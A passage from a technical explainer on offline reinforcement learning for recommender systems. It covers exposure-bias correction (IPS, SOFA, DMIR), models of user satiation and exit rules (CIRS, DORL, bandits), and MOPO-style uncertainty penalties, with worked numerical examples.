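The benefit is greatest when some propensities are tiny but the guesses are reasonable. Suppose a model guesses that the 100 people who almost never see the niche video would watch 25% of it, and the true figure is 20%. The estimate is 0.365 if none of them appears in the logs and 0.315 if one does. The rare viewer now shifts the estimate by 0.05 instead of 0.2, because the large weight applies only to the error in the guess. If the guesses are also poor, the large weights can shift the estimate nearly as much as before.

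Results in recommendation are mixed. *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) includes a doubly robust method and an IPS method as baselines. The doubly robust method had a higher hit ratio over the top 20 positions than the IPS method on data from two review sites, Ciao (0.268 against 0.264) and Epinions (0.222 against 0.197), but a lower one on Yelp (0.179 against 0.198).

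### SOFA: from better predictions to better policies

To test whether IPS also leads to better policies, Huang and colleagues (2020) built SOFA, a simulator that corrects the logs with IPS before fitting the user model. They compared it with an otherwise identical simulator that uses no correction. Both predict ratings with matrix factorization. A simulated user clicks on an item if its predicted rating is above 3 and it has not already appeared in the session, and otherwise skips it. The reward is 1 for a click and −2 for a skip.

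In each simulator, the researchers trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from recommending each item. The policy usually recommends the item with the highest estimate. Sessions last ten recommendations.

They then tested both policies in a third simulator, built from users' ratings of randomly chosen items. These ratings cover few user-item pairs, so one version of the test limited recommendations to items the user had rated in this random sample, and the other filled in the missing ratings with a model fitted to the sample.

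IPS improved the predicted ratings on both datasets, but on Coat it did not improve predictions of clicks:

| User model | Yahoo!R3 squared error | Yahoo!R3 click accuracy | Coat squared error | Coat click accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without IPS | 2.263 | 76.1% | 1.217 | 83.0% |
| With IPS | 1.518 | 88.9% | 1.129 | 82.7% |

The Yahoo!R3 errors are larger than in the previous table partly because Huang and colleagues tried to match the real spread of ratings as well as tuning SOFA for accuracy. Models with the lowest squared error tend to predict ratings near the middle of the distribution. On these data, that makes simulated users skip almost everything, so a policy can learn little from them.

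During training, the policies in the uncorrected simulator consistently received more clicks than those in SOFA. In the unbiased simulator, the SOFA policies did better in three of the four tests, so choosing the policy with more clicks during training would usually have meant choosing the worse one. In the fourth test, where the policies could choose from only ten songs per user on Yahoo!R3, there was little difference.

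The uncorrected simulator predicts more clicks for any policy, even a random one, so the higher click counts in training do not by themselves prove exploitation. The test results are more informative because they show that the bias also changed which items the policies learned to recommend, mostly for the worse. Correcting the bias improved the policies even on Coat, where click accuracy did not rise.

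IPS did not always help. Huang and colleagues varied the strength of positivity bias in their artificial data from 0 (ratings appear at random) to 1 (the full bias described above). The SOFA policies did better than the uncorrected ones when the strength was above roughly 0.5. Below that, they did about as well over five recommendations but worse over ten. The researchers suggest that IPS gave too much weight to the low ratings in the logs and so underestimated how much users would like the items.

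Even at a strength of 0.5, a five-star pair is about eight times as likely to appear in the logs as a one-star pair, so a fairly large bias may be needed before IPS helps. The threshold probably depends on the amount of data, because more ratings would reduce the variance and these logs contained only about 4,500. When the bias was weak, the user model with IPS predicted clicks more accurately than the uncorrected one but produced worse policies over ten recommendations, so click accuracy was a poor guide to which model to use.

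In their 2022 comparison of state encoders, Huang and colleagues used SOFA to recheck an earlier finding from an uncorrected simulator, that a state tracker with an attention mechanism works best. They reproduced the result on Yahoo!R3 but not on Coat. However, they also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and added more trackers, and the original study had not used Coat, so the failure may be unrelated to bias.

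### When exposure and tastes change over time

The propensities so far are fixed over time, but most items attract attention only briefly. Suppose a user would give a movie four stars when it is new and two stars a few years later, and the logs capture the first rating with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.1. The average over the two periods is 3. A single propensity for the movie gives both ratings the same weight, so the first counts four times as much on average and the weighted average is 3.6. Weighting the first rating by 1/0.4 and the second by 1/0.1 corrects the average to 3.

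Huang, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2021), in *It Is Different When Items Are Older*, call this *dynamic selection bias* and prove that ordinary IPS is biased when exposure and tastes both change. Their method, DANCER, uses a separate propensity for each period. To look for such changes, they divided about 100,000 MovieLens movie ratings into seven groups by the age of the movie. Models that took age into account better predicted both which ratings would appear and what the ratings would be.

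But more detailed propensities are harder to estimate. When the researchers counted each movie's ratings in each period, they predicted exposure less well than when they ignored time, probably because many of the counts were tiny. Their better estimates came from models that share information across movies.

In a simulation based on MovieLens, DANCER predicted ratings better than methods that use fixed propensities. A test on ratings of randomly shown items would be more convincing, but the Yahoo!R3 and Coat datasets, which contain such ratings, have no timestamps. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) applies time-dependent propensities to recommenders that predict a user's next choice from recent ones.

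### Causal user models

Researchers can also model how exposure and preferences produce the logs, instead of reweighting them. Li and colleagues do this in DMIR, which combines a user model and a policy designed to work together. They give the example of pumpkins and Christmas trees, which may be equally popular over a whole year but peak at different holidays, so a fixed correction for popularity would treat them the same in every season. DMIR includes each item's current popularity as a cause of the user's response, along with hidden preferences that change over time under the influence of the user's friends. It then estimates how the user would respond if the system itself chose the item.

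DMIR also changes how the policy handles items that a user has never seen. Clicks and purchases provide few clear examples of dislike, so many recommenders pick unseen items at random and label them disliked. But *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that a missing click does not necessarily mean the user dislikes the item. Most users have not seen an unpopular item, so this labeling penalizes it further and strengthens popularity bias.

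DMIR avoids labelling random items as "disliked" by splitting a user's history into two sequences, one for likes and one for dislikes. If someone liked a cooking video, disliked a football clip and then liked a comedy sketch, the first sequence contains the cooking video and the sketch, with a blank between them, and the second contains only the football clip. The same neural network encodes both sequences, and the policy uses the difference between the two encodings. Li and colleagues also found that most of the other reinforcement learning methods they tested on Ciao did better without the random "disliked" items.

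DMIR had a much higher hit ratio over the top 20 positions than SOFA: 0.500 against 0.334 on Ciao, 0.572 against 0.295 on Epinions and 0.641 against 0.407 on Yelp. But the two systems differ in their policies as well as their user models. More importantly, the test environment was itself a matrix factorization model fitted to logged data, with a rule that lowered interest in repeated items. It could therefore contain the exposure bias the methods are meant to remove, and a method that corrects the bias well might even score lower as a result. SOFA's tests used ratings on random items and are better evidence about debiasing, even though the measured differences were smaller.

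DMIR's theoretical guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The assumed causes must be correct, and the network of friends must vary enough to reveal the hidden preferences. To recover *n* hidden preference values, the proof requires 2*n* + 1 sufficiently different states of the network, so 64 values require 129 states.

### Hidden confounders

A confounder is a factor that influences both which items a user sees and how the user responds. Being a fan is a confounder for the niche video. A user model that can identify the fans needs no weights. If fans cannot be identified from the data, estimated propensities will not fix the problem, because they give fans and other users the same weight.

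In principle, a platform can avoid confounding because it has all the information its recommender used. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows how ordinary engineering practices bring it back. Suppose a team adds a feature to its recommender, then removes it a day later to simplify the system. The newest logs come from a policy that used the feature, but the team now fits a click model without it. In a simulation with 400,000 samples, the click rate fell after such a change and recovered the next day, once the logs came from a policy that did not use the feature.

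The error can persist in an A/B test of two recommender versions. If only one version uses the extra feature but both train on the combined logs, the simpler version's data stays confounded for as long as the test runs, and the test will exaggerate the feature's value. Training each version on its own logs solves the problem but leaves less data for each. Another remedy is to fit the click model with all the features, then use that model to train a simpler policy.

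Researchers who fit user models to public logs often cannot use the second remedy, because the data may not include everything the platform's recommender used. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that when a confounder is missing from the data, researchers generally cannot determine the effect of an action without further assumptions or information.

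One possible source of information is a proxy, a recorded variable correlated with the missing one. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested proxies in three simulated problems, including one in which the best bid for an advertisement depends on the user's hidden value to the advertiser. Policies that used a proxy earned about 65% more reward than policies without one, and their advantage grew as the confounding became stronger. Part of that advantage may simply come from knowing more about each user, since the standard policies did not have access to the proxy.

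Random exposure is more reliable where a platform is willing to allow it. If the system picks items at random, nothing about the user can influence which items are shown, so a factor missing from the logs cannot confound the estimates.

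## Adding boredom and exit to the user model

Correcting exposure bias gives a better estimate of how much each person likes each item, but people also tire of things they like. *Satiation* is the fall in a user's satisfaction with an item after recent exposure to similar items. If the user model leaves out satiation, the policy isn't rewarded for varying its recommendations.

### Why fixed tastes reward repetition

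Suppose a user watches 90% of a cooking video and 70% of a music video, as long as the previous video came from the other category. If two videos in a row come from the same category, she watches only half as much of the second. The old recommender always alternated, so a user model fitted to its logs predicts 90% and 70% and makes no error on those logs.

Here are the returns of two possible 30-video sessions, without a discount:

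| Session | Simulated return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking only | 27.0 | 13.95 |
| Cooking and music in turn | 24.0 | 24.0 |

A policy trained on this model will learn to show only cooking videos, and the user will get little more than half of what the old recommender gave her. If she leaves after three cooking videos in a row, the true return is only 1.8.

Banning repeat videos does not help, because a large platform has thousands of cooking videos. Planning ahead does not help either when predictions depend only on the user and the item, because showing a cooking video now has no effect on the reward for showing another one later. The best plan is to show the item with the highest prediction every time, so reinforcement learning has no advantage over a supervised recommender.

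### Evidence that repetition puts people off

Two analyses of logs suggest that the problem is real. For the CIRS paper, Gao and colleagues studied 7,176 Kuaishou users from August 5 to 11, 2020. These people viewed 3.1 million videos a total of 34.2 million times, or about 680 views per person per day, so they were heavy users even if they skipped many of the videos within seconds.

Each video has one to four of 31 category tags. The researchers grouped the views by how many videos with the same tag the user had watched in one hour, and separately by the time since the user had last watched a video with the same tag. They then averaged the watch ratio and the time spent in the comments section for each group. Both averages were lower when the user had watched more videos with the same tag, and when less time had passed since the last one. The smallest group contained 31,277 views, so chance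 is an unlikely explanation.

In the DORL paper, Gao and colleagues looked at whether people came back the next day. They used a month of Kuaishou logs from KuaiRand-27K, the largest release of KuaiRand, and LFM-1b, a music dataset with 1.09 billion listening events by 120,322 Last.fm users. They measured repetition by the repeat rate, which is the number of views in a day divided by the number of different categories (or videos, tracks or artists). Someone who views 20 videos across three categories has a category repeat rate of 6.67.

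Active users tend to have high repeat rates and are also more likely to return, so the researchers compared only people with similar numbers of daily views. In nearly every activity group, in both the video and the music data, users with higher repeat rates were less likely to return the next day. Kuaishou avoids recommending the same video twice, so its evidence is mainly about repeated categories.

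None of this shows that repetition caused the dissatisfaction. The hourly count is especially hard to interpret because someone who skips through videos quickly will fit more of them into an hour. Fifty similar videos in an hour leave at most 72 seconds for each on average, including any time in the comments. Low watch ratios can therefore produce high counts as well as result from them.

A user who has just seen 50 similar videos may be tired of the app rather than the category. The recommender may also have shown its best matches first, leaving only weaker ones.

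The analysis of next-day return avoids the problem with the hourly count, but it has others. Among people who watch 100 videos a day, a higher category repeat rate means they saw fewer categories. These people may have narrower interests and less reason to return, whatever the recommender does. Much of the listening on Last.fm is also self-chosen, so a high repeat rate there may reflect a favorite album rather than the recommender's choices. Leftover differences in activity within each group probably bias the result against the finding, which makes it somewhat more convincing. An experiment that randomly assigned some people a repetitive feed would be much stronger evidence.

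### How CIRS models satiation

CIRS is a system that adds satiation to the user model. It starts with an ordinary DeepFM prediction of how much user *u* likes item *i*, written $\hat y_{ui}$. It then computes an *exposure effect*, which grows with the number of similar items the user has seen earlier in the session:

$$e_t(u,i) = \alpha_u \beta_i \sum_{l:\,t_l<t} \exp\left(-\frac{t-t_l}{\tau}\times \text{dist}(i,i_l)\right)$$

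The sum covers each earlier item $i_l$, shown at time $t_l$. The distance dist(*i*, *i_l*) is small for similar items. On Kuaishou data, it is the number of category tags that only one of the two videos has. The parameter α_u is the user's sensitivity to repetition, and β_i measures how quickly users tire of the item, so a pop song might have a higher β than a piece of classical music. The parameter τ controls how fast the effect fades.

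Predicted satisfaction is the user's interest divided by one plus the exposure effect:

$$\hat r_{ui}^{\,t} = \frac{\hat y_{ui}}{1+e_t(u,i)}$$

Gao and colleagues fit the interests, sensitivities and wear-out rates together on the logs. The estimated sensitivities were higher for more active users, and the wear-out rates were higher for more popular videos.

While the policy trains, it produces a different sequence of recommendations from those in the logs, so CIRS recomputes the exposure effect from the policy's simulated session instead of the logged history. If the policy has just recommended three cooking videos, the reward for a fourth is lower, even if no user in the logs ever saw four in a row.

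The user from the example above has an interest of 0.9 in cooking and 0.7 in music. Suppose each video has one tag, so the distance is 0 within a category and 2 between categories. Suppose also that τ is two steps and the multiplier in front of the sum is 0.5. After three cooking videos, each contributes exp(0) = 1 to the exposure effect of a fourth. The effect is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the predicted satisfaction is 0.9 / 2.5 = 0.36. For a music video, the three contributions are exp(−1), exp(−2) and exp(−3), which add up to 0.55. The effect is about 0.28, and the predicted satisfaction is 0.7 / 1.28, or 0.55.

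| Cooking videos just watched | Satisfaction with another cooking video | Satisfaction with a music video |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

A policy that looked only one step ahead would switch to music after the second cooking video.

Time appears in the formula only as a multiple of distance, so the exposure effect never fades when the distance is 0. If the user watches three cooking videos and then ten music videos, the old cooking videos still contribute 3 to the sum and the music adds 0.58. Predicted satisfaction with another cooking video is 0.32, which is lower than before the break. This conflicts with the Kuaishou finding that satisfaction was higher after a longer gap. Adding a small constant to the distance would let the effect fade.

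CIRS learns from the logs which users and videos are more prone to satiation, but the overall strength of boredom during training is largely a setting. Time is measured in seconds in the logs and in recommendation steps in the simulation, so CIRS uses a separate τ for each. Gao and colleagues chose the two values by grid search and plotted the cumulative satisfaction that each pair achieved. CIRS also multiplies the exposure effect by 10 during policy training.

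### How test environments represent boredom

The test environments use a cruder rule. The session ends if the policy breaks the exit rule, and the policy loses all the reward it could still have earned. Until then, the reward for a recommendation does not fall as similar items accumulate.

| Test environment | A recommendation ends the session if | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| VirtualTaobao (in CIRS) | its distance from any of the last five is below 3.0 | 50 |
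| KuaiEnv (in CIRS) | it shares a category with the previous one | 100 |
| KuaiRec and KuaiRand (in DORL) | it shares a category with any of the previous four | 30 |

VirtualTaobao is the public version of the simulated online shop described earlier. Each session originally had a preset length, which Gao and colleagues replaced with the exit rule. KuaiEnv uses the watch ratios from KuaiRec.

The published KuaiEnv rule has a small wording error. It ends a session when "more than" *n_Q* of the last *N* items share a category with the new one, but both settings are 1, so no session could end. Several methods had short sessions, so a single match must have been enough. The DORL paper sets *M* = 0 and *N* = 4, so more than zero matches in the previous four recommendations end the session.

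These rules are assumptions about when people leave, not estimates, and real users seem far more tolerant. To see 50 videos with the same tag in an hour without breaking the DORL rule, a user would have to get through at least 246 videos, at less than 15 seconds each on average. Yet the Kuaishou logs contain more than 31,000 views in the group with that much repetition.

The VirtualTaobao rule is strange in a different way. Each recommendation is a list of 27 numbers between 0 and 1, and two such lists drawn at random are about 2.1 apart on average. With a threshold of 3.0, almost any random second recommendation is close enough to the first to end the session. A policy has to jump between extreme values to keep its simulated customers, and it is not obvious that this is a good way to treat a bored shopper.

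### Results with and without the satiation model

To test whether modeling satiation helps, Gao and colleagues compared CIRS with an otherwise identical version without the exposure effect. Both train with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm.

In VirtualTaobao, both versions improved at first. The version without the exposure effect, which treats tastes as fixed, then became unstable and got worse with further training, while CIRS settled at a balance between reward per step and session length. The decline is consistent with user-model exploitation.

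The KuaiEnv results are harder to explain in terms of boredom. Both versions reached the maximum session length of 100 recommendations after about 160 rounds of training, so the policy evidently did not need a model of satiation to learn to avoid the exit rule. CIRS earned more in total because its watch ratio per video was higher after about 180 rounds. It also performed better when the researchers limited KuaiEnv sessions to 30 recommendations.

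The VirtualTaobao experiment limited sessions to ten recommendations and lowered the distance threshold to 1.0, and the two versions performed about equally well. Random recommendations are rarely that close together, so the looser rule gave a policy much less to learn about repetition.

The researchers then made the simulated users in KuaiEnv more sensitive to repetition by lengthening the window in which a repeated category ends the session. With a window of four or more, neither version did better than the simpler methods, and with *N* = 5 both did worse than plain DeepFM. That method draws each recommendation at random, favoring items with high predictions, and does no planning. The same kind of model supplies the interest estimates for both reinforcement learning policies.

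Long sessions are possible even with a long window. Yu and colleagues trained a plain actor-critic policy that lasted almost the full 30 steps on KuaiRec, under a window of four if their library's exit rule has the same settings as the DORL paper's. The failure at *N* = 5 is therefore more likely to be a problem in training the CIRS policies than a limit on what any policy could achieve.

In VirtualTaobao, the researchers raised the distance threshold to as much as 5, and both versions again lost to the simple baseline. But among any three points in a 27-dimensional unit cube, at least two are within about 4.24 of each other, so with a threshold of 5 the third recommendation always ends the session, whatever the policy does. The result therefore measures only which policy chose the best first few items, not how well the policies handle boredom.

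### Did the policies learn boredom or the exit rule?

In the KuaiEnv test, a policy trained on a user model with fixed tastes learned to last for 100 recommendations. This raises the question of whether something in the training simulation discouraged repetition, because otherwise the policy should have triggered the exit rule almost immediately.

The simplest explanation is that the exit rule also ends simulated sessions during training. The policy would then lose future reward whenever it repeated a category, and the critic would learn to assign low values to states near an exit. The papers do not state what ends a training session, so confirming this requires the released code, but several details support it.

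Gao and colleagues argue in the DORL paper that unlimited practice sessions with a user model help a policy learn what makes users leave. A policy can learn this from such sessions only if some of them end in an exit. The policies that learned directly from logs also had some access to the exit rule, because the researchers used it to split the logs into sessions. The DORL paper states that the test environments are unavailable during training, but this could refer to the true rewards and not to the exit rule.

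Another is the suggestion in the CIRS paper that reinforcement learning policies did poorly with very sensitive users because such users gave them no opportunity to explore. Exploration happens mostly in training, so this explanation makes the most sense if these users were leaving then as well.

The EasyRL4Rec library also fits the explanation. In Yu and colleagues' sample code, the training environment returns a signal after each recommendation indicating whether the session has ended. The paper does not specify what triggers the signal.

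If the exit rule is active in training, the policy learns to satisfy the researchers' own description of when users leave. This is a reasonable test of whether an algorithm can plan around a known constraint, but weak evidence that it has learned anything about boredom from data. The setup also puts methods such as DeepFM and UCB at a disadvantage, because their training does not include the rule. Training with one exit rule and testing with another would distinguish learning about boredom from learning to satisfy a particular rule.

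Some of the library's own results suggest that a policy can satisfy the rule while recommending very few videos. On KuaiRec, a PPO policy had an average session length of 30, the maximum, but a coverage of only 0.0015. Yu and colleagues define coverage as the proportion of possible states and actions that a policy explores. If in practice it is the share of the 3,327 test videos that the policy recommended, the policy used only five videos. If it is the share of the 10,728 training videos, the policy used 16, which is still too few for a session of 30 different videos. The policy probably ran in the library's test mode that allows repeats.

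Five is also the smallest number of videos that can rotate forever under the DORL rule, provided that no two share a category. Each video returns only after four others have been shown, so it is never among the previous four. Real people would presumably tire of the same five videos, but a simulated user with this exit rule would stay until the end. The policy would have exploited the exit rule just as other policies exploit errors in predicted rewards.

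This criticism applies less to CIRS than to the others, because CIRS estimates something about satiation from logged behavior. But KuaiEnv is a poor test of that part of the model. Its rewards are watch ratios that stay fixed until the user leaves, so it cannot show whether CIRS correctly predicts a gradual loss of interest. A better test would compare the predictions with real watch ratios in feeds that randomize how often each category repeats.

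### Other models of satiation and departure

The best policy depends heavily on whether satiation wears off. Under the exit rules, once a category has left the window, the user behaves as if it had never appeared. In the CIRS formula, satiation with an identical set of tags lasts for the whole session.

*Rebounding bandits*, a model that Liu Leqi and colleagues introduced in 2021, assume gradual recovery. A bandit is a simple reinforcement learning problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a set of options, here categories of items. In a rebounding bandit, each category *k* has a satiation level *s*, which rises when the system recommends the category and decays when it does not. Without random noise, the reward and the next satiation level are

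$$r_{k,t} = b_k - \lambda_k s_{k,t} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{k,t+1} = \gamma_k\,(s_{k,t}+u_{k,t})$$

Here b_k is the reward from a fresh user, λ_k is the strength of satiation, and u is 1 if the system recommends the category at that step and 0 otherwise. In this model γ_k is the share of satiation that remains after each step, not a discount factor.

Suppose cooking has a base reward of 0.9, with λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5. Four cooking videos in a row earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55. If the system instead pauses for three steps after the third video, satiation falls from 0.875 to 0.11, and the next cooking video earns 0.86. A policy can return to a favorite category regularly if it leaves enough time in between. In the CIRS formula, by contrast, a pause has no effect on satiation when the videos have identical tags.

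Leqi and colleagues proved that if every category has the same satiation dynamics and there is no noise, choosing the category with the highest current reward is optimal. When categories recover at different speeds, the system may need to plan ahead, for example by saving a favorite for later. It must also estimate how quickly each category recovers, which requires logs or experiments that include both repetition and pauses.

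*Departing bandits*, which Omer Ben-Porat and colleagues introduced in 2022, make a different assumption about why people leave. A user who dislikes a recommendation may leave for good, but similarity between recommendations plays no role. If a user clicks with probability *p* and leaves with probability *q* after each recommendation that she does not click, then repeating the same option earns an expected

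$$\frac{p}{(1-p)\,q}$$

clicks before she leaves. With *q* = 0.5, an option with a 90% click rate earns 18 clicks and one with a 70% click rate earns 4.7. If all users have the same tastes, the best policy is to repeat one option forever, which is precisely what an exit rule punishes. Variety can still be useful in this model when the system does not know a new user's tastes, because each response helps to reveal them.

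A policy can therefore look excellent or terrible depending on which departure model the researchers choose. The field evidence gives some support to satiation with recovery, since the Kuaishou users watched more of a video when more time had passed since the last similar one. But the longest gaps in that analysis were seven to eight hours, and many of them must have included a break from the app or a night's sleep. The data therefore cannot show whether users had recovered from one category of video or were just generally rested. They also provide little evidence of how quickly interest recovers over the next few videos, which is what a policy has to account for within a session.

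Newer work also covers what happens after a session ends. Some simulators separately model the user's immediate response, the end of the session and the return to the app. Qingpeng Cai and colleagues at Kuaishou (2023) trained a policy to shorten the time between a user's sessions. This objective can capture harm that session length misses, as when a user watches a long, repetitive feed and then stays away the next day.

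Return behavior is harder to learn from logs than viewing behavior. Users in the CIRS field study averaged about 680 views a day each, but decided only once a day whether to come back the next day. A model also has to work out which of the day's recommendations affected that decision. A policy could also exploit errors in the model's predictions of return, and a policy that plans over several days could do so repeatedly.

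## Penalizing uncertain predictions

Debiasing the logs and modeling boredom both correct errors that researchers already know about. *Pessimism* is a more general defense that scores actions with little supporting data below their predicted value, so a policy gains less from errors that nobody has identified. On a live platform, a rule such as UCB instead scores uncertain items above their predicted value, because trying them reveals how much people like them.

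*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman et al., 2021) states the principle as choosing the policy that does best in the worst possible world. Most researchers who train on a learned model follow a simpler rule and subtract a penalty from each predicted reward.

### The penalized reward

The penalized reward comes from MOPO, the method for general offline reinforcement learning that also supplied the telescoping lemma:

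$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here r̂ is the reward that the user model predicts, *u* is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about recommending item *a* in state *s*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy trains on r̃ instead of r̂. The action norm constraint in Virtual Taobao was a similar but cruder rule.

Consider again the catalog of 1,000 videos that are all truly worth 0.5. The standard deviation of the model's error is 0.05 for the 900 popular videos and 0.3 for the 100 rare ones. If *u* is this standard deviation and λ is 2.5, each popular video loses 0.125 and each rare one loses 0.75. The best-looking videos of each kind then typically score as follows:

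| λ | Best popular video | Best rare video |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

With λ = 2.5, the popular video usually wins, but a rare video with an especially large error still wins in about a third of such catalogs. The winning score is now close to the true value of 0.5.

The penalty benefits users when one popular video is truly worth 0.9. Without the penalty, some overrated rare video almost always scores higher. With λ = 2.5, the popular video scores about 0.78 and ranks first about 96% of the time.

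The penalty hurts good videos with little data. A rare video with a true value of 0.8 scores only 0.05 on average after the penalty, and it beats the best popular video about one time in nineteen. Even without the penalty, it would be the top choice only about one time in twelve, because another rare video with a more favorable error would usually outrank it. Most of the difficulty in finding it therefore comes from the lack of data.

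### MOPO's guarantee

Yu and colleagues prove in the MOPO paper that a policy trained on the penalized reward cannot do much worse than any policy that stays where the model is reliable. Write ε(π) for the total discounted uncertainty that a policy π meets in simulation:

$$\varepsilon(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, u(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The condition is that the penalty covers the gap between simulated and true return for every policy:

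$$\lambda\,\varepsilon(\pi) \ \ge\ \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi)\right|$$

If it holds, and if training finds the policy π̂ with the highest penalized return, then for any comparison policy π

$$J_{\text{true}}(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-2\lambda\,\varepsilon(\pi)$$

The proof takes three steps:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi)-\lambda\varepsilon(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-\lambda\varepsilon(\pi)\ \ge\ J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-2\lambda\varepsilon(\pi)$$

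The first inequality holds because the penalty is at least as large as any overestimate of π̂'s return. The second holds because π̂ has the highest penalized return. The third allows for the model underestimating π's return, which introduces the factor of 2.

The strength of the guarantee depends on which policy the learned policy is compared with. In a one-step version of the example with λ = 2.5, a policy that always shows a popular video worth 0.9 has an allowance of 2 × 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so the learned policy must achieve at least 0.65. If the video worth 0.9 is rare, the allowance is 1.5 and the guaranteed minimum is −0.6, which is useless because watch ratios cannot be negative.

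A model fitted to the logging policy's data should be fairly accurate for the actions that policy usually takes, which makes the logging policy a natural comparison. Yu and colleagues conclude that the learned policy should perform at least about as well as the logging policy. If the condition holds, the penalized return is also a lower bound on the true return, so an operator could use it as a cautious forecast.

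### Why the condition is hard to check

Checking the condition requires knowing the model's true error, which depends on responses nobody has recorded. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly notes that the ideal MOPO-style penalty is a distance between the real environment and the learned one, which nobody can calculate without knowing the real environment.

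Even in the 1,000-video example, where the standard deviations are known exactly, λ = 2.5 does not satisfy the condition, because the error is larger than the penalty for about 12 videos. Covering all 1,000 errors with 95% probability requires a λ of about 4. At that λ, the rare video truly worth 0.8 outranks the best popular one only about one time in 500.

Sessions make the problem harder because an error can also affect later rewards. Yu and colleagues offer a bound that requires only a limit on the size of the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is λ times the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, where λ is γ/(1 − γ), or 9 when γ = 0.9. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event.) A distance of 0.1 then gives a penalty of 0.9, nearly the maximum reward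 for a video. In practice, they tune λ and replace the distance with an estimate that, as they acknowledge, has no theoretical guarantee.

Gao and colleagues point out in the DORL paper that, in recommenders, the next state is uncertain only because the user's response is uncertain. The state tracker is a fixed formula, so a correct prediction of the response also gives the correct next state. Researchers can therefore focus on uncertainty about responses, but they still need to know how much an error in predicting one response changes the value of the rest of the session.

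The most serious problem is errors that all the models in an ensemble share. For the niche video that the platform showed mostly to fans, every model predicts about 0.92, while the true average is 0.36. If their predictions differ by only 0.01, λ would have to be 56 to offset the error. A λ that large would cancel the predicted reward of nearly every other video. An ensemble of user models that all ignore boredom has the same problem.

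On simulated robots, MOPO can fall well short of what the theorem suggests. One dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, takes half its data from a fully trained policy. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, copying the logged actions scored 111.9, the model-based algorithm that MOPO builds on scored 56.0 without a penalty, and MOPO scored 23.7. A policy copied from the data should have low uncertainty, so MOPO should have come close to it. MOPO beat copying on ten of the twelve datasets, but *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that it often fails to recover expert-level performance when the data contain it.

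### Lack of knowledge and irreducible noise

Uncertainty about a response has two sources: a lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce (*epistemic* uncertainty), and variation that remains however much data there is (*aleatoric* uncertainty).

Suppose half the viewers of a video play all of it and the other half skip it immediately, and nothing in the data predicts who will do which. If a full play counts as 1 and a skip as 0, the responses have a standard deviation of 0.5. After five views, the estimated average has a standard error of 0.22, so it could easily be much too high. After 50,000 views, the standard error is only 0.002, although the next viewer's response is still just as hard to predict.

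The return is an average, so a policy that maximizes it should be penalized for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but not for noise. Penalizing noise makes the recommender avoid divisive videos even when the model's estimate of their popularity is exact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how methods like MOPO typically penalize epistemic uncertainty, measured by disagreement within an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for real robots and also targets epistemic uncertainty.

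But MOPO's own formula is different. Each model in the ensemble predicts both an average and a spread, and the penalty is the largest predicted standard deviation. Gao and colleagues use nearly the same rule in DORL:

$$P_U = \max_{k}\ \sigma_k^2$$

Here σ²_k is the variance that copy *k* of the user model predicts for the response. To learn it, each copy minimizes the average of

$$\frac{(y-f_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma_k^2$$

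where *y* is the logged response and *f_k* is the predicted average. A small σ² makes the first term large when the prediction misses, and a large σ² makes the second term large. For a video with plenty of data, the best σ² is the average squared miss, which is mostly noise in how people respond. For a video with almost no data, very little constrains σ² at all.

Gao and colleagues describe P_U as combining both kinds of uncertainty. The formula, however, never compares the average predictions of the different copies. Here are two videos in an ensemble of three:

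| | Divisive video, well logged | Obscure video, barely logged |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted by each copy | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Standard deviation predicted by each copy | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| DORL's penalty, the largest predicted variance | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the three averages | 0 | 0.08 |
| Sum of the average predicted variance and the variance of the averages | 0.09 | 0.09 |

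DORL's penalty is nine times as large for the video that the model has learned well. The sum in the last row, which is the standard variance of an ensemble, does not distinguish the two videos because it includes both disagreement and noise. Only the variance of the averages is larger for the obscure video.

*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) also presents the largest predicted variance as capturing both kinds of uncertainty. The two may be correlated in real data, since a neural network may predict a larger variance for unfamiliar items, but the formula does not ensure this.

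### How well the measures find real errors

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six measures of uncertainty with the true errors of learned models. They used simulated robots, for which the correct next state is available. In one test, they fitted models to one dataset and measured the errors on data from other policies.

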